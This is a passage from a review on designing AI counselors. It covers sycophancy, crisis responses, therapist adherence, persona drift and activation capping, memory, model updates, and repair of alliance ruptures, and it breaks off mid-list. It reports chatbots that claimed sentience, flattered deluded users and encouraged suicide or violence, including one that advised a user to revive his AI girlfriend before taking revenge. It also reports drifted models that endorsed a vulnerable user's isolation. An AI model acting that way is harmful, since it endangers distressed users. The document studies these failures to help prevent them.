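Endorsement can do much more damage when the user has a delusion, a belief that does not change despite contrary evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) analyzed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some had answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

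The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They used a Gemini model to apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, though agreement on some codes was very poor. Because suicidal and violent messages are sensitive, two researchers read every message the model had labeled as either. They kept the label on 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent.

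By these codes, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. But another code, applied to 36.3% of messages, was for summarizing what the user had said. Summarizing is also an ordinary counseling skill, so the 70% includes some messages that would be harmless in another conversation.

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in all but one of the logs. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

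The researchers also checked what the chatbots did in the messages that followed a suicidal or violent thought.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feeling | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind violent thoughts more than three times as often as they discouraged violence. When a person reaches a dangerous conclusion, a counselor needs to challenge it as well as acknowledge the feeling behind it.

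These percentages don't measure how likely a chatbot is to harm a user. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so every log in the study had to contain signs of it. The same 19 logs could have been found among 20,000 similar users or 200 million. The study also had no comparison group, so the chatbots may have flattered unharmed users just as often.

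The logs also cannot show how far the chatbots caused the delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to produce delusions. This is plausible, but testing it would require following people from before their delusions began.

Designers can still learn from these cases what a counselor should not do. If a user writes that the neighbors are sending messages through the router, the counselor can acknowledge how frightening that must be. It should say once, plainly, that it does not think this is happening, without debating the evidence at length. It can then ask how the user has been sleeping and whether someone they trust could help them see a doctor soon. It should never claim to be conscious or tell users they have been chosen for something.

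### What is unknown about frequency

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, August 2026) reviewed 119 papers and listed 22 types of harm. The research it covers is still too limited to establish how common these harms are. Of the 29 studies of chatbots as mental health support, 18 tested them on prepared messages or cases, and only two examined patients' conversations with a chatbot. Six of the seven papers on delusions and psychosis were theoretical. The seventh used simulated users and found that chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it.

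Prepared messages can show that a model is capable of a harmful reply, but not how many users receive one or whether they believe it, ignore it or act on it. In their review, Diel and colleagues found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. One survey in the review suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content, but a single survey isn't enough to establish this. The review also left out papers on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

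The review cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Nobody outside the company has verified this figure, and it includes people in distress whether or not a chatbot harmed them. It is still useful for planning, since at the same rate a service with 100,000 users would have about 150 people in severe distress. The rate is probably higher among users of an AI counselor than among users of a general assistant.

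### Making a model too stubborn

Training a model to stick to its answers, as a remedy for sycophancy, may also make it ignore good reasons to change them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using four small open models and questions of fact and mathematics. The user responded to a right answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking, "Are you sure?", and to a wrong answer by supplying a note with evidence for the right one. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and correct it in the second.

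Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1%. Given a note with evidence, the four models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. They corrected fewer, 40% to 56%, when the same note began with "I think", as though it were the user's own claim.

The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct itself when shown evidence. Three of the four models had a similar trade-off on three of the four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B, which had seldom given in before the training, did not become firmer. Training the models to resist pressure and to correct themselves at the same time helped, but every model still failed to improve at both on at least one set of questions. This may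 be partly because the two behaviors depend on many of the same model components.

Larger models may do better, and counseling questions rarely have answers as clear as these. But the problem could be worse in counseling, because nearly all the evidence comes from the user, who often introduces it with "I think". A counselor that treats every objection as pressure will miss the important ones. Similarly, when models in the FIGS tests were told to put accuracy first, most began withholding validation that was warranted.

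### Three replies to one message

A hypothetical user, Daniel, writes that his sister Ruth told the whole family about his divorce before he was ready. He says he is going to block her number tonight and never speak to her again, and asks, "I'm right, aren't I?"

A counselor who endorses Daniel's belief and plan replies: "You're absolutely right. Someone who loved you would never do that. Cutting her off is a healthy boundary, and you owe her nothing." This may feel good to read, but the counselor has judged Ruth's character from one message. The reply may also make it harder for Daniel to admit he was hasty if he later regrets the break.

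A cold counselor replies, "Ending a relationship over one disclosure is disproportionate. Your sister may have meant well. Speak to her calmly before you decide." Some of this may be good advice, but the counselor hasn't acknowledged that Ruth took something from Daniel. It also assumes, without knowing, that there was only one disclosure. Daniel will probably defend his plan or leave.

The third counselor acknowledges Daniel's anger and examines his plan: "That was your news, and she told it before you could. No wonder you're furious. I can't tell from one evening whether cutting her off is right. Has she done things like this before, or was this out of character?" The counselor agrees that Daniel had a right to tell his own news, which his account supports, but it leaves the decision open and asks a question whose answer could change either of their minds.

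*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that separates the endorsing reply from the third one. A reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model moves toward it, and the reply is less sound as a result. Daniel's question is a cue, and both replies move toward it by taking his side about the news. Only the endorsing reply becomes less sound, because it presents a guess about Ruth as a fact. The test is useful as a checklist, but it is not a proven measure because the researchers have tried it on only 48 items.

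The counselor's next step should depend on Daniel's answer. If he says that Ruth is usually the person he calls first, the counselor can ask what he thinks she was trying to do, and whether he could mute her for a week instead. If he says, "You're supposed to be on my side," he has given the counselor no new information, so it can tell him that it wants to help him make a choice he will still be glad of, and keep the question open.

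But suppose Daniel says that Ruth has been giving his new address to an ex-wife who has threatened him. The counselor should then change its view, tell him that ending contact may be a sensible way to protect himself, and help him think about his safety. A counselor trained to oppose estrangement in every case would not give him this help.

### When safety comes before persona

The counselor should put safety first if a user may be about to attempt suicide, seriously injure themselves or attack someone. It should stay on the subject even if the user has rejected a challenge twice. A request for gentle replies or role-play does not override this, and the counselor should leave any role and speak plainly.

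An AI counselor can stay warm without endorsing a harmful belief or plan. Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, so a counselor should not respond to the word "suicide" by reciting a phone number and ending the conversation. If the risk is unclear, it should ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide, and whether they have a plan, the means and a time in mind. A user who says they sometimes wish they would not wake up needs that conversation, but if they have the means at hand, they need help from another person immediately.

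When the danger is immediate, the counselor should:

- say clearly that the user should not act on the thought
- urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line, and to get someone they trust to stay with them
- ask them to move away from whatever they might use, or from the person they might hurt
- give no information that would make the act easier

When a user threatens violence, the counselor can acknowledge their humiliation or rage in a sentence, but it should not discuss whether the target deserves it. It should never delay refusing to support the violence in order to please the user. In one of the logs, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company for destroying his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

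Diel and colleagues report that chatbots usually give adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but can judge a case to be more or less serious than professionals do. Many of the users Moore and colleagues studied had repeated crises, so crisis-line numbers may not be enough for everyone. The researchers suggest that trained crisis responders could read the conversations that software flags and join the chat. A service that does this has to tell users beforehand who may read their messages and have enough staff to respond at night.

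## Keeping it consistent while it adapts to the person

An AI counselor should keep the same values and limits with every user, and mostly the same manner throughout a long conversation. Its safety rules should hold as firmly in the third hour as in the first minute. But its method should vary with the client. A widower and a student with exam nerves, for example, should not get the same breathing exercise. Research on human therapists gives little support for applying one method rigidly to everyone.

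### How closely therapists follow the manual

Many therapies have a manual that describes what the therapist should do and in what order. Researchers use "adherence" to mean how closely a therapist follows the manual and "competence" to mean how skillfully the therapist applies its methods. If clients improved because treatment was uniform, those with the most adherent therapists should improve most.

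On average, therapists who follow a treatment's prescribed methods more closely or deliver them more skillfully don't get better results. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) reviewed 36 studies and found that outcome had a correlation of .02 with adherence and .07 with competence, neither significantly different from zero. The correlation for adherence corresponds to 0.04% of the variation in how well clients do, compared with about 8% for the alliance.

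*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with 62 studies. Adherence still had no significant link with outcome (r = .06). Competence did (r = .17), but the correlation was only .03 in the seven studies that accounted for differences between therapists' results. ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes* reports that Bergvall and colleagues also found no link between therapists' skill in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and their patients' results in ordinary psychiatric clinics.

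The method may still matter. Many of these studies were clinical trials, in which researchers train therapists to follow one manual and monitor them closely, so the therapists differ little in how well they follow it. The results suggest that a therapist who already follows a sound method gains little by following it more strictly. They don't show what happens when a counselor has no method, as may be the case with a general-purpose chatbot.

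Power and colleagues also looked at treatment integrity, which combines following the method, doing it skillfully and keeping other methods out. Higher integrity was associated with better outcomes, with correlations of .15 and .23 in two analyses. These came from only seven samples, and the original researchers defined integrity differently.

### When therapists press on with the technique

Adherence can also become a problem within a single relationship. *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) studied 30 depressed clients, half of whom also took medication. In one early session per client, the researchers counted how often the therapist used a central technique of cognitive therapy, pointing out a cause and effect within the client, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Other raters scored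 the alliance in the same sessions.

At the end of treatment, clients with a better alliance had fewer symptoms on the interviewer's depression scale (r = −.59), while those whose therapists used the technique more had more symptoms (r = .44). Descriptive analyses of the sessions suggested that this was partly because therapists sometimes tried to fix a strained alliance by returning to the rationale and techniques of cognitive therapy, which seemed to make the strain worse.

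Suppose a client says that writing down thoughts feels pointless. A therapist who presses on might reply that "this is pointless" is itself a negative thought and suggest writing it down. This reply follows the manual, but the client learns that any objection will lead to more homework.

The evidence for this is weak. The study had only four therapists, and the technique had no significant link with the other two outcome measures, or with any outcome measure halfway through treatment. The therapists may also have used the technique more with clients who were already hard to help. Still, a language model with a firm script could easily make the same mistake, because it is instructed to explain the exercise again. An AI counselor should at least stop the exercise when the user objects to it.

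### Why a useful technique can show no correlation

Therapists adjust what they do to each client. *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) calls this responsiveness and describes it at every time scale, from the choice of treatment to changes made halfway through a remark. The paper argues that responsiveness makes simple correlations between technique and outcome untrustworthy.

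An invented example shows why. Three clients need different numbers of explanations per session to understand their treatment. Each one would improve by 10 points with enough explanation, and loses 2 points for every explanation they need but don't get:

improvement = 10 − 2 × (explanations needed − explanations given)

| Client | Explanations needed | Improvement if the therapist gives 1, 3 and 5 | Improvement if the therapist gives 1, 3 and 4 | Improvement if everyone gets 1 |
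|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

In this example, every explanation helps, as the last column shows. A perfectly responsive therapist gives three clients 1, 3 and 5 explanations, and all three improve equally. A researcher comparing them would find no link between explanations and improvement. If the therapist falls slightly short with client C, who got the most explanations, that client improves least and the correlation turns negative.

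A method could therefore help when therapists know when to use it, even though the correlation between adherence and outcome is only .02. The same argument weakens the case against technique in the study by Castonguay and colleagues. *Treatment adherence*, a paper on therapist flexibility, adds that some studies found a curved relationship between adherence and outcome, which a straight-line correlation would miss.

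Researchers can run a fairer test with software than with human therapists, because they can't easily tell a therapist to ignore what a client needs. When a user objects to an exercise, the program could choose at random among explaining it differently, asking about the objection and offering another exercise. Researchers could then compare how those users were doing weeks later, and the comparison would not depend on the counselor's judgment of who needed what. They would have to exclude users in crisis and tell the others about the experiment.

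### Building a method into a chatbot

Designers can give an AI counselor a method by describing it in the system prompt or by writing software that moves the conversation through stages. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in an eight-day trial with 66 Farsi speakers. All three chatbots in the trial ran on GPT-4o, and two of them taught the Self-Attachment Technique, in which people practice comforting an imagined version of themselves as a child.

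The structured chatbot had 12 stages, from a greeting to feedback on an exercise. At each stage, a language model checked whether the user had said enough to move on. The program also stored information about the user and picked exercises to suit the user's current state. The second chatbot had the same instructions in one long prompt. The third was given almost no instructions and no information about the technique.

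Users rated the structured chatbot, which has 12 stages, as more natural (3.96 out of 5) than the single-prompt chatbot (3.04) and the unguided model (3.21). This may be because its messages were much shorter, averaging 230 characters against 409 and 635 for the other two, which gave users more turns to speak. The three chatbots did not differ significantly on trust, empathy, memory or satisfaction, and the unguided one had the highest average for empathy.

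The structured chatbot differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear whether the stages, the memory or the short messages made it seem natural. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone felt better. But the stages came in a mostly fixed order and their timing depended on the user, which makes the design a useful compromise between structure and responsiveness.

Timing is easier to automate than judgment. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 mildly to moderately distressed young adults one session of CBT with a chatbot. According to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), a second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signaled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique, and finally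 to closing. Sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages.

Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists. A score of 40 out of 66 counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration. It did worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting the technique to them. Herbener told Dolan that the chatbot showed promise in keeping to the protocol but might have trouble adapting to different people. Therapists rely on that kind of flexibility, and keeping to a protocol barely predicts outcome.

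The comparison with humans is rough, because the result depends heavily on which therapists are used and the raters knew they were reading AI. The chatbot scored about the same as therapists in the six best human studies (d = −.08) and half a standard deviation higher than those in five medium-quality studies. The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* describes a more favorable result from a Nature Medicine study run by the company Limbic, in which language models with an added clinical reasoning system outscored human therapists. But ratings of therapists' technique only weakly predict their clients' outcomes, so a high score for a chatbot is not good evidence that it helps people.

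### How a model drifts from its persona

An AI counselor can start a conversation with a sound method and good limits and lose both by the end. Such a change in a model's dispositions during a conversation is called persona drift. Reading transcripts can reveal it, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure it inside the model.

As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, or activations. The researchers told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per character. The researchers averaged the activations for each character that the model had played convincingly. They did the same for the model's ordinary behavior as a helpful assistant.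 In simplified form, the axis is the difference:

v = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the characters

The position of any later reply is the dot product h · v, where h is the reply's average activations. A high value means the model is acting much as it does by default, and a low value means it has moved toward another character.

The team then had three other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. All three tested models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. An AI counselor therefore works mainly in one of the two kinds of conversation where the models drifted most.

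The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so "drift" may not be the slow slide the word suggests. The message explained little of how far that reply had moved from the one before. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience led to low positions, while practical questions led to high ones. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a criminal and returned to its usual range after several requests for ordinary explanations. A practical question may therefore help steady a counselor, but the counselor can't keep changing the subject whenever someone is upset.

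Changing an AI counselor's manner may also change its limits. Across thousands of role-play prompts, models that had moved further from their default assistant persona were more likely to answer a harmful question (correlations of .39 to .52). Distance alone does not make a model harmful, since an angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon often gave harmful answers.

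Lu and colleagues describe examples of this with simulated vulnerable users. One user told Qwen about a trauma and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen supported the withdrawal, told the user "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. Llama was cautious at first with a user who was becoming attached to it, but later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Testing only each model's first reply would not have revealed these problems.

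### Holding a model in range

The researchers also tried to prevent drift as the model writes, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position, τ, and corrects any activations that fall below it:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. A reply at position 7 stays as it is, but a reply at position 3 is pushed up the axis by 2, to 5. The rest of its activations don't change, so the model can still respond to what the user said.

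The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models stayed supportive and suggested that the users also turn to other people.

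These replays are chosen examples, so they don't show how often drift harms real users. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and simulated users may escalate in ways that people don't. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which a company usually doesn't have if it rents a model from another firm.

The axis measures distance from a general assistant, but a good counselor's persona may differ from a general assistant's. Even a model firmly at the assistant end could flatter its users or give them too much advice. A team using this method for counseling would first need to measure its intended persona, including how it behaves with distressed users, and set the limits around that persona. Training can also make drift less likely.

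### What the counselor remembers

Starting a new conversation may undo some of the model's drift, but it also erases what the user and counselor agreed on. A saved memory can restore that agreement. In the trial by Elahimanesh and colleagues, the structured chatbot wrote a short summary after every three messages, recording emotional patterns, preferences and personal details. Users rated its memory slightly higher than that of the other chatbots (3.68 compared with 3.35 and 3.26), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

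The wording of a summary can affect every later conversation with the user. If Nadia wanted to cancel her job interview, a careless summary might be "Nadia avoids challenges." A better one would be "On Tuesday Nadia wanted to cancel an interview because she feared going blank. She planned to practice with her sister." The careless version presents one bad evening as a trait, and the counselor may still treat her as timid after she has found a job.

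Memory could also preserve drift. If the counselor promised to be with a user forever, and the summary records a "special bond", the next conversation starts from that mistake. A summary should therefore keep the user's goals, agreed tasks, preferences and any known risks, and leave out the counselor's declarations about the relationship. Users should be able to read and correct it.

### When the company changes the model

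An update can change the persona overnight. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man had spent months building a romantic companion on GPT-4o. He said OpenAI's withdrawal of the model had "lobotomized" her. She used to talk about anything, but now told him there were things they couldn't discuss. He tried to recreate her on another company's service, but called the result "a xerox of a Xerox".

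He is only one case, and most people who use an AI counselor are not in love with it. But Vecchione and colleagues also cite research by De Freitas and others on companion chatbots, which found that users can react with something like grief when an update makes the companion seem like a different being. Users usually have no say in an update and no record of what changed.

The man's experience also shows that memory and persona are separate. He could describe his companion to another system, but the description did not reproduce how she had responded. A company that carries its users' notes over to a new model can't assume the counselor will feel the same to them.

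Never changing the model would be worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that it validated them too much. If OpenAI had promised to keep every version, it would have had to keep that fault. A new refusal may also be an improvement, even if it feels like a rejection to the user. A company can still tell users in advance what will change and why, and let them finish a piece of work with the old version if it is safe. If a user then writes "you're different today", the new version should acknowledge the change, because denying it would give the user good reason to stop trusting the counselor.

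### What to fix and what to vary

The counselor should keep the same values and limits, and give the same facts, regardless of who is asking or how long they have been talking. Its manner should stay recognizable, though its replies can vary in length, directness and humor. Its method should vary most, within a small set of evidence-based approaches, and should be less directive with users who resist direction. The table shows how this applies to each part of the design.

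| Part of the design | Keep fixed | Let vary | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | No help with suicide or violence | The wording, and the support it offers | It refuses early on and gives in an hour later |
| Facts | The substance of the answer | Detail, order and tone | A sad user and a cheerful user get different answers |
| Claims about itself | It is an AI and promises only what it can do | How often the subject comes up | It tells a lonely user that they have a unique bond |
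| Manner | Calm, friendly and respectful | Length, directness and humor | It becomes devoted or mystical as the user grows more emotional |
| Challenge | Willingness to question a harmful plan | When and how it does so | It stops questioning users who have become attached to it |
| Method | A few tested approaches, each used for a stated reason | The exercise, its timing and its pace | It answers an objection by explaining the same exercise again |
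| Memory | Agreed goals and tasks, until the user changes them | The user's current mood and priorities | It treats last month's crisis as today's |
| Model version | The standards every version must meet | The wording and the underlying model | Users learn of an update from a change in how it treats them |

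## Noticing and repairing a strained relationship

Even a counselor that keeps its limits and adapts its method will sometimes misjudge a user. It may press for details the user finds humiliating, or suggest an exercise that has already failed. This can cause a rupture in the alliance, and repair is what the therapist and client do to restore it. Language models are good at labeling ruptures in a written conversation, but clinicians are less impressed by how the models respond to them.

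### Withdrawal and confrontation

In a withdrawal rupture, the client moves away from the therapist or the work by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing just to avoid conflict. In a confrontation rupture, the client moves against the therapist or the work by complaining, refusing or trying to take control. If a counselor asks a client to list worrying thoughts, "ok, whatever you think" may be withdrawal, and "how is a list supposed to help me?" is confrontation. Clients can also do both at once.

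Psychologists Catherine Eubanks, J. Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran developed the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), which observers use to find ruptures in recorded sessions. It has seven markers of withdrawal and seven of confrontation. The chat messages below are invented.

| Type | Marker | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Minimal response | "idk" |
| Withdrawal | Abstract talk | "Families are complicated for everyone, I suppose." |
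| Withdrawal | Storytelling or a change of subject | "Anyway, guess what my neighbor did." |
| Withdrawal | Denial of an evident feeling | "The divorce? Doesn't bother me." |
| Withdrawal | Deference or appeasement | "You know best. I'll do it." |
| Withdrawal | Emotion that doesn't fit the content | "He screamed at me for an hour lol" |
| Withdrawal | Self-criticism or hopelessness | "No point. I ruin everything." |
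| Confrontation | Rejecting the therapist's suggestion | "Breathing exercises are useless." |
| Confrontation | Self-defense | "I had a good reason not to go, so don't lecture me." |
| Confrontation | Control or pressure | "Just tell me how to fix this." |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the therapist | "You don't understand a word I say." |
| Confrontation | Complaint about an activity | "I hate this diary." |
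| Confrontation | Complaint about the arrangements | "Why does it have to be every day?" |
| Confrontation | Complaint about progress | "Three weeks and I feel exactly the same." |

A minimal response counts as a rupture only if it shuts down the therapist's attempt to engage the client. Some people always write briefly, so a counselor has to compare a message with the same user's earlier ones. A four-word reply is a stronger sign of a rupture when the user normally writes paragraphs.

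Clients report far fewer ruptures than observers see. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) reviews studies in which observers found withdrawal in every session. They found confrontation in 91% of sessions with the 3RS and in 43% with another scale. In studies that relied on client reports, clients noted ruptures in only 25% to 68% of cases, even though each case usually included several sessions. Observers may be counting trivial moments, and clients may overlook or forgive some ruptures. Either way, a satisfaction score at the end of a chat would probably miss most withdrawals.

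The 3RS also lists ten ways to respond. The example replies are again invented.

| Repair strategy | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Clarify a misunderstanding | "I meant that one meeting, not your whole job." |
| Change the task or goal | "Let's leave the list and talk it through." |
| Explain the reason for a task | "An example would show us what sets the worry off." |
| Invite thoughts and feelings about the therapist or the work | "How was that question for you?" |
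| Acknowledge one's own part | "I kept asking after you'd said it was hard." |
| Disclose one's own experience of the exchange | "I'm hesitant to say more." |
| Link the rupture to a pattern between therapist and client | "I think this happened on Monday too, when I suggested calling her." |
| Link it to a pattern in the client's other relationships | "You've said you go quiet with your manager. Is this similar?" |
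| Validate the client's guardedness | "It makes sense to hold back if you feel judged." |
| Redirect or refocus the client | "Could we go back to what happened on Sunday?" |

Some of these strategies fix a problem quickly, while others explore what it meant to the client. Muran gives an example of exploration in which a patient arrived excited about a singer's rude gesture during the Super Bowl halftime show. Her therapist hadn't heard about it, and she told him he didn't care about the things that mattered to her. When he tried to understand, she cut him off. After a silence, he admitted that he was hesitant to say anything.

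The patient then became withdrawn. When the therapist asked about this, she said she feared he would reject her for speaking so strongly. He later returned to her disappointment, and she told him that he sometimes didn't take her seriously. If he had just apologized for missing the show, he might never have learned this.

An AI counselor shouldn't claim to feel hesitant, but it can describe what happened in the conversation, for example by saying, "I've asked you three questions in a row, and your answers have become shorter."

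### Whether repair improves results

In a 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,314 patients, Eubanks, Muran and Safran found that patients whose ruptures were repaired had better outcomes than those whose ruptures were not (r = .29, 95% confidence interval .10 to .47). They also report the analysis in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019). The correlation is about as large as the one between alliance and outcome, but much less certain. Across the confidence interval, the variance shared by repair and outcome ranges from 1% to 22%.

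Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) describes the comparison group differently, as clients who had either unresolved ruptures or none. It suggests that a repaired rupture might even help a client more than an untroubled relationship. The chapter's abstract mentions only unrepaired ruptures, so the evidence for this is weak and gives no reason to provoke a rupture.

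Ruptures are associated with worse outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −.21 in four studies with 301 clients. It included only studies that measured ruptures directly, by asking about tension or having observers code the sessions. But 12 of the 18 results came from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, and the analysis didn't test whether repair made a difference.

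As with the alliance itself, early improvement may explain part of these links, so neither meta-analysis shows that repair causes improvement. Drug and Alcohol Findings still advises therapists to assume that repair helps, which is sensible because a careful attempt has little downside.

Muran, who has studied ruptures for almost 30 years, has more basic doubts about how studies measure them. Many studies infer a rupture from a drop in the client's alliance rating, and a repair from the rating's recovery, without ever observing the rupture. Some count any drop, while others require a full point or one standard deviation. In the studies Muran lists, the share of cases with a repair ranges from 15% to 81%, partly because these definitions differ.

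Muran also asks whether clients' ratings measure alliance or compliance, since an early study found that friendly, submissive patients reported better alliances. Ratings from an AI counselor's politest users could be just as misleading. The best-known model of how repair unfolds, which Safran and Muran published in 1996, is based on 16 sessions from eight cases. Muran calls the larger study that is still needed "a longstanding regret and ambition."

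*Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance* (Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried, 2018) did find agreement among clinicians on timing. In the study, 69 therapists described ruptures, 177 suggested ways to respond, and 134 experts nominated by their peers rated the strategies behind those responses. The experts favored validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture in the session where it happened. They generally thought that pointing out the client's patterns or trying to change them would work better in a later session. An AI counselor should therefore be slow to use the two strategies that link a rupture to a pattern, especially if it knows about the user's other relationships only from a few messages.

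Some clients may not need to explore strains in their relationship with the counselor. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) propose making repair the main treatment for some patients, an added module for others, and no part of treatment for the rest. They have not yet tested this scheme.

### Whether training in repair helps

Teaching therapists to repair ruptures has not clearly improved their patients' outcomes. The same 2018 meta-analysis pooled six studies with 276 trainees and found a correlation of .11 between training and outcome, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −.09 to .30). The link was stronger when the training was closer to CBT, when treatment was brief, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. An earlier meta-analysis found a benefit, and Muran describes the evidence as mixed.

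Training in handling ruptures seems to change how therapists and patients talk to each other. Muran and colleagues taught trainee therapists a 30-session CBT for personality disorders, then added this training after session 8 for one group and session 16 for the other. Afterward, the therapists were more affirming and open, and less critical and controlling. Their patients expressed themselves more and deferred to them less.

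### Why models can label ruptures better than they repair them

*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with 22 clinicians and clinical trainees. The researchers adapted 21 short chatbot conversations from the 3RS manual, each with one or two kinds of rupture. Each participant read seven conversations, labeled the ruptures, described how they would respond, and rated a repair by each model from 1 to 5.

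| Measure | Experts | ChatGPT 5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the reference category (six options) | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched the exact marker (14 options) | 55.8% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Average rating of repairs | Not rated | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.95 |

The models had an advantage in labeling because the conversations came from the manual and the prompt included the manual's definitions, so a model could match a telling phrase to a definition. Experts who knew the 3RS well or moderately well chose the right category more often than other experts (80.2% compared with 63.5%), but years of clinical experience made no significant difference. The test apparently measured knowledge of the labels more than clinical skill.

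The reference labels may sometimes be wrong too. In one conversation, the research team labeled the user's reply as defensiveness, a form of confrontation, but all seven experts who read it called it a minimal response, a form of withdrawal. The experts considered the whole conversation and often said they were unsure. The models relied on explicit statements, although real users often leave the important part unsaid.

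There is no such reference label for a repair, because a good reply depends on the person and on what has already happened. The experts mainly complained that the models moved on to solutions before exploring the problem. They also said that the models sounded scripted and assumed feelings the user hadn't mentioned. In one conversation, the user wanted to explain the background, but the model kept pressing its plan.

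The models also relied on a few strategies. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of its 21 repairs, and ChatGPT validated the user's guardedness in 10. The experts used all ten strategies and often combined several in one answer. One expert described validating the client, explaining something and then asking a question.

The study was partly unfair to the models, though. Their prompt limited them to a single strategy and a one-sentence reply, while the experts could describe several steps. One expert thought the repairs were generally "pretty effective" as first responses. Nobody rated the experts' own repairs, so it is unclear whether a clinician's single sentence would have scored above 3. A fairer test would follow each repair over several turns.

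### How ALLY simulates a rupture

*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ALLY, a simulator in which language models play a counselor and a client who repair strains in their relationship during a CBT session. The resulting dialogues could also serve as training data.

Each simulated client has three or four triggers, which are kinds of request that can hurt or feel safe depending on how the counselor makes them. One client, Marcus, is afraid of going to the movies alone. Asking him for details hurts if the counselor presses him after he hesitates, but feels safe if the counselor explains why the details might help and lets him choose how much to tell.

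Each exchange has five steps:

1. The counselor sends a message.
2. A model that knows the client's triggers scores how much the message stings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). It also scores how openly the counselor responds to any strain, from 0 to 2.
3. Fixed rules use these scores to update the client's hidden alliance state.
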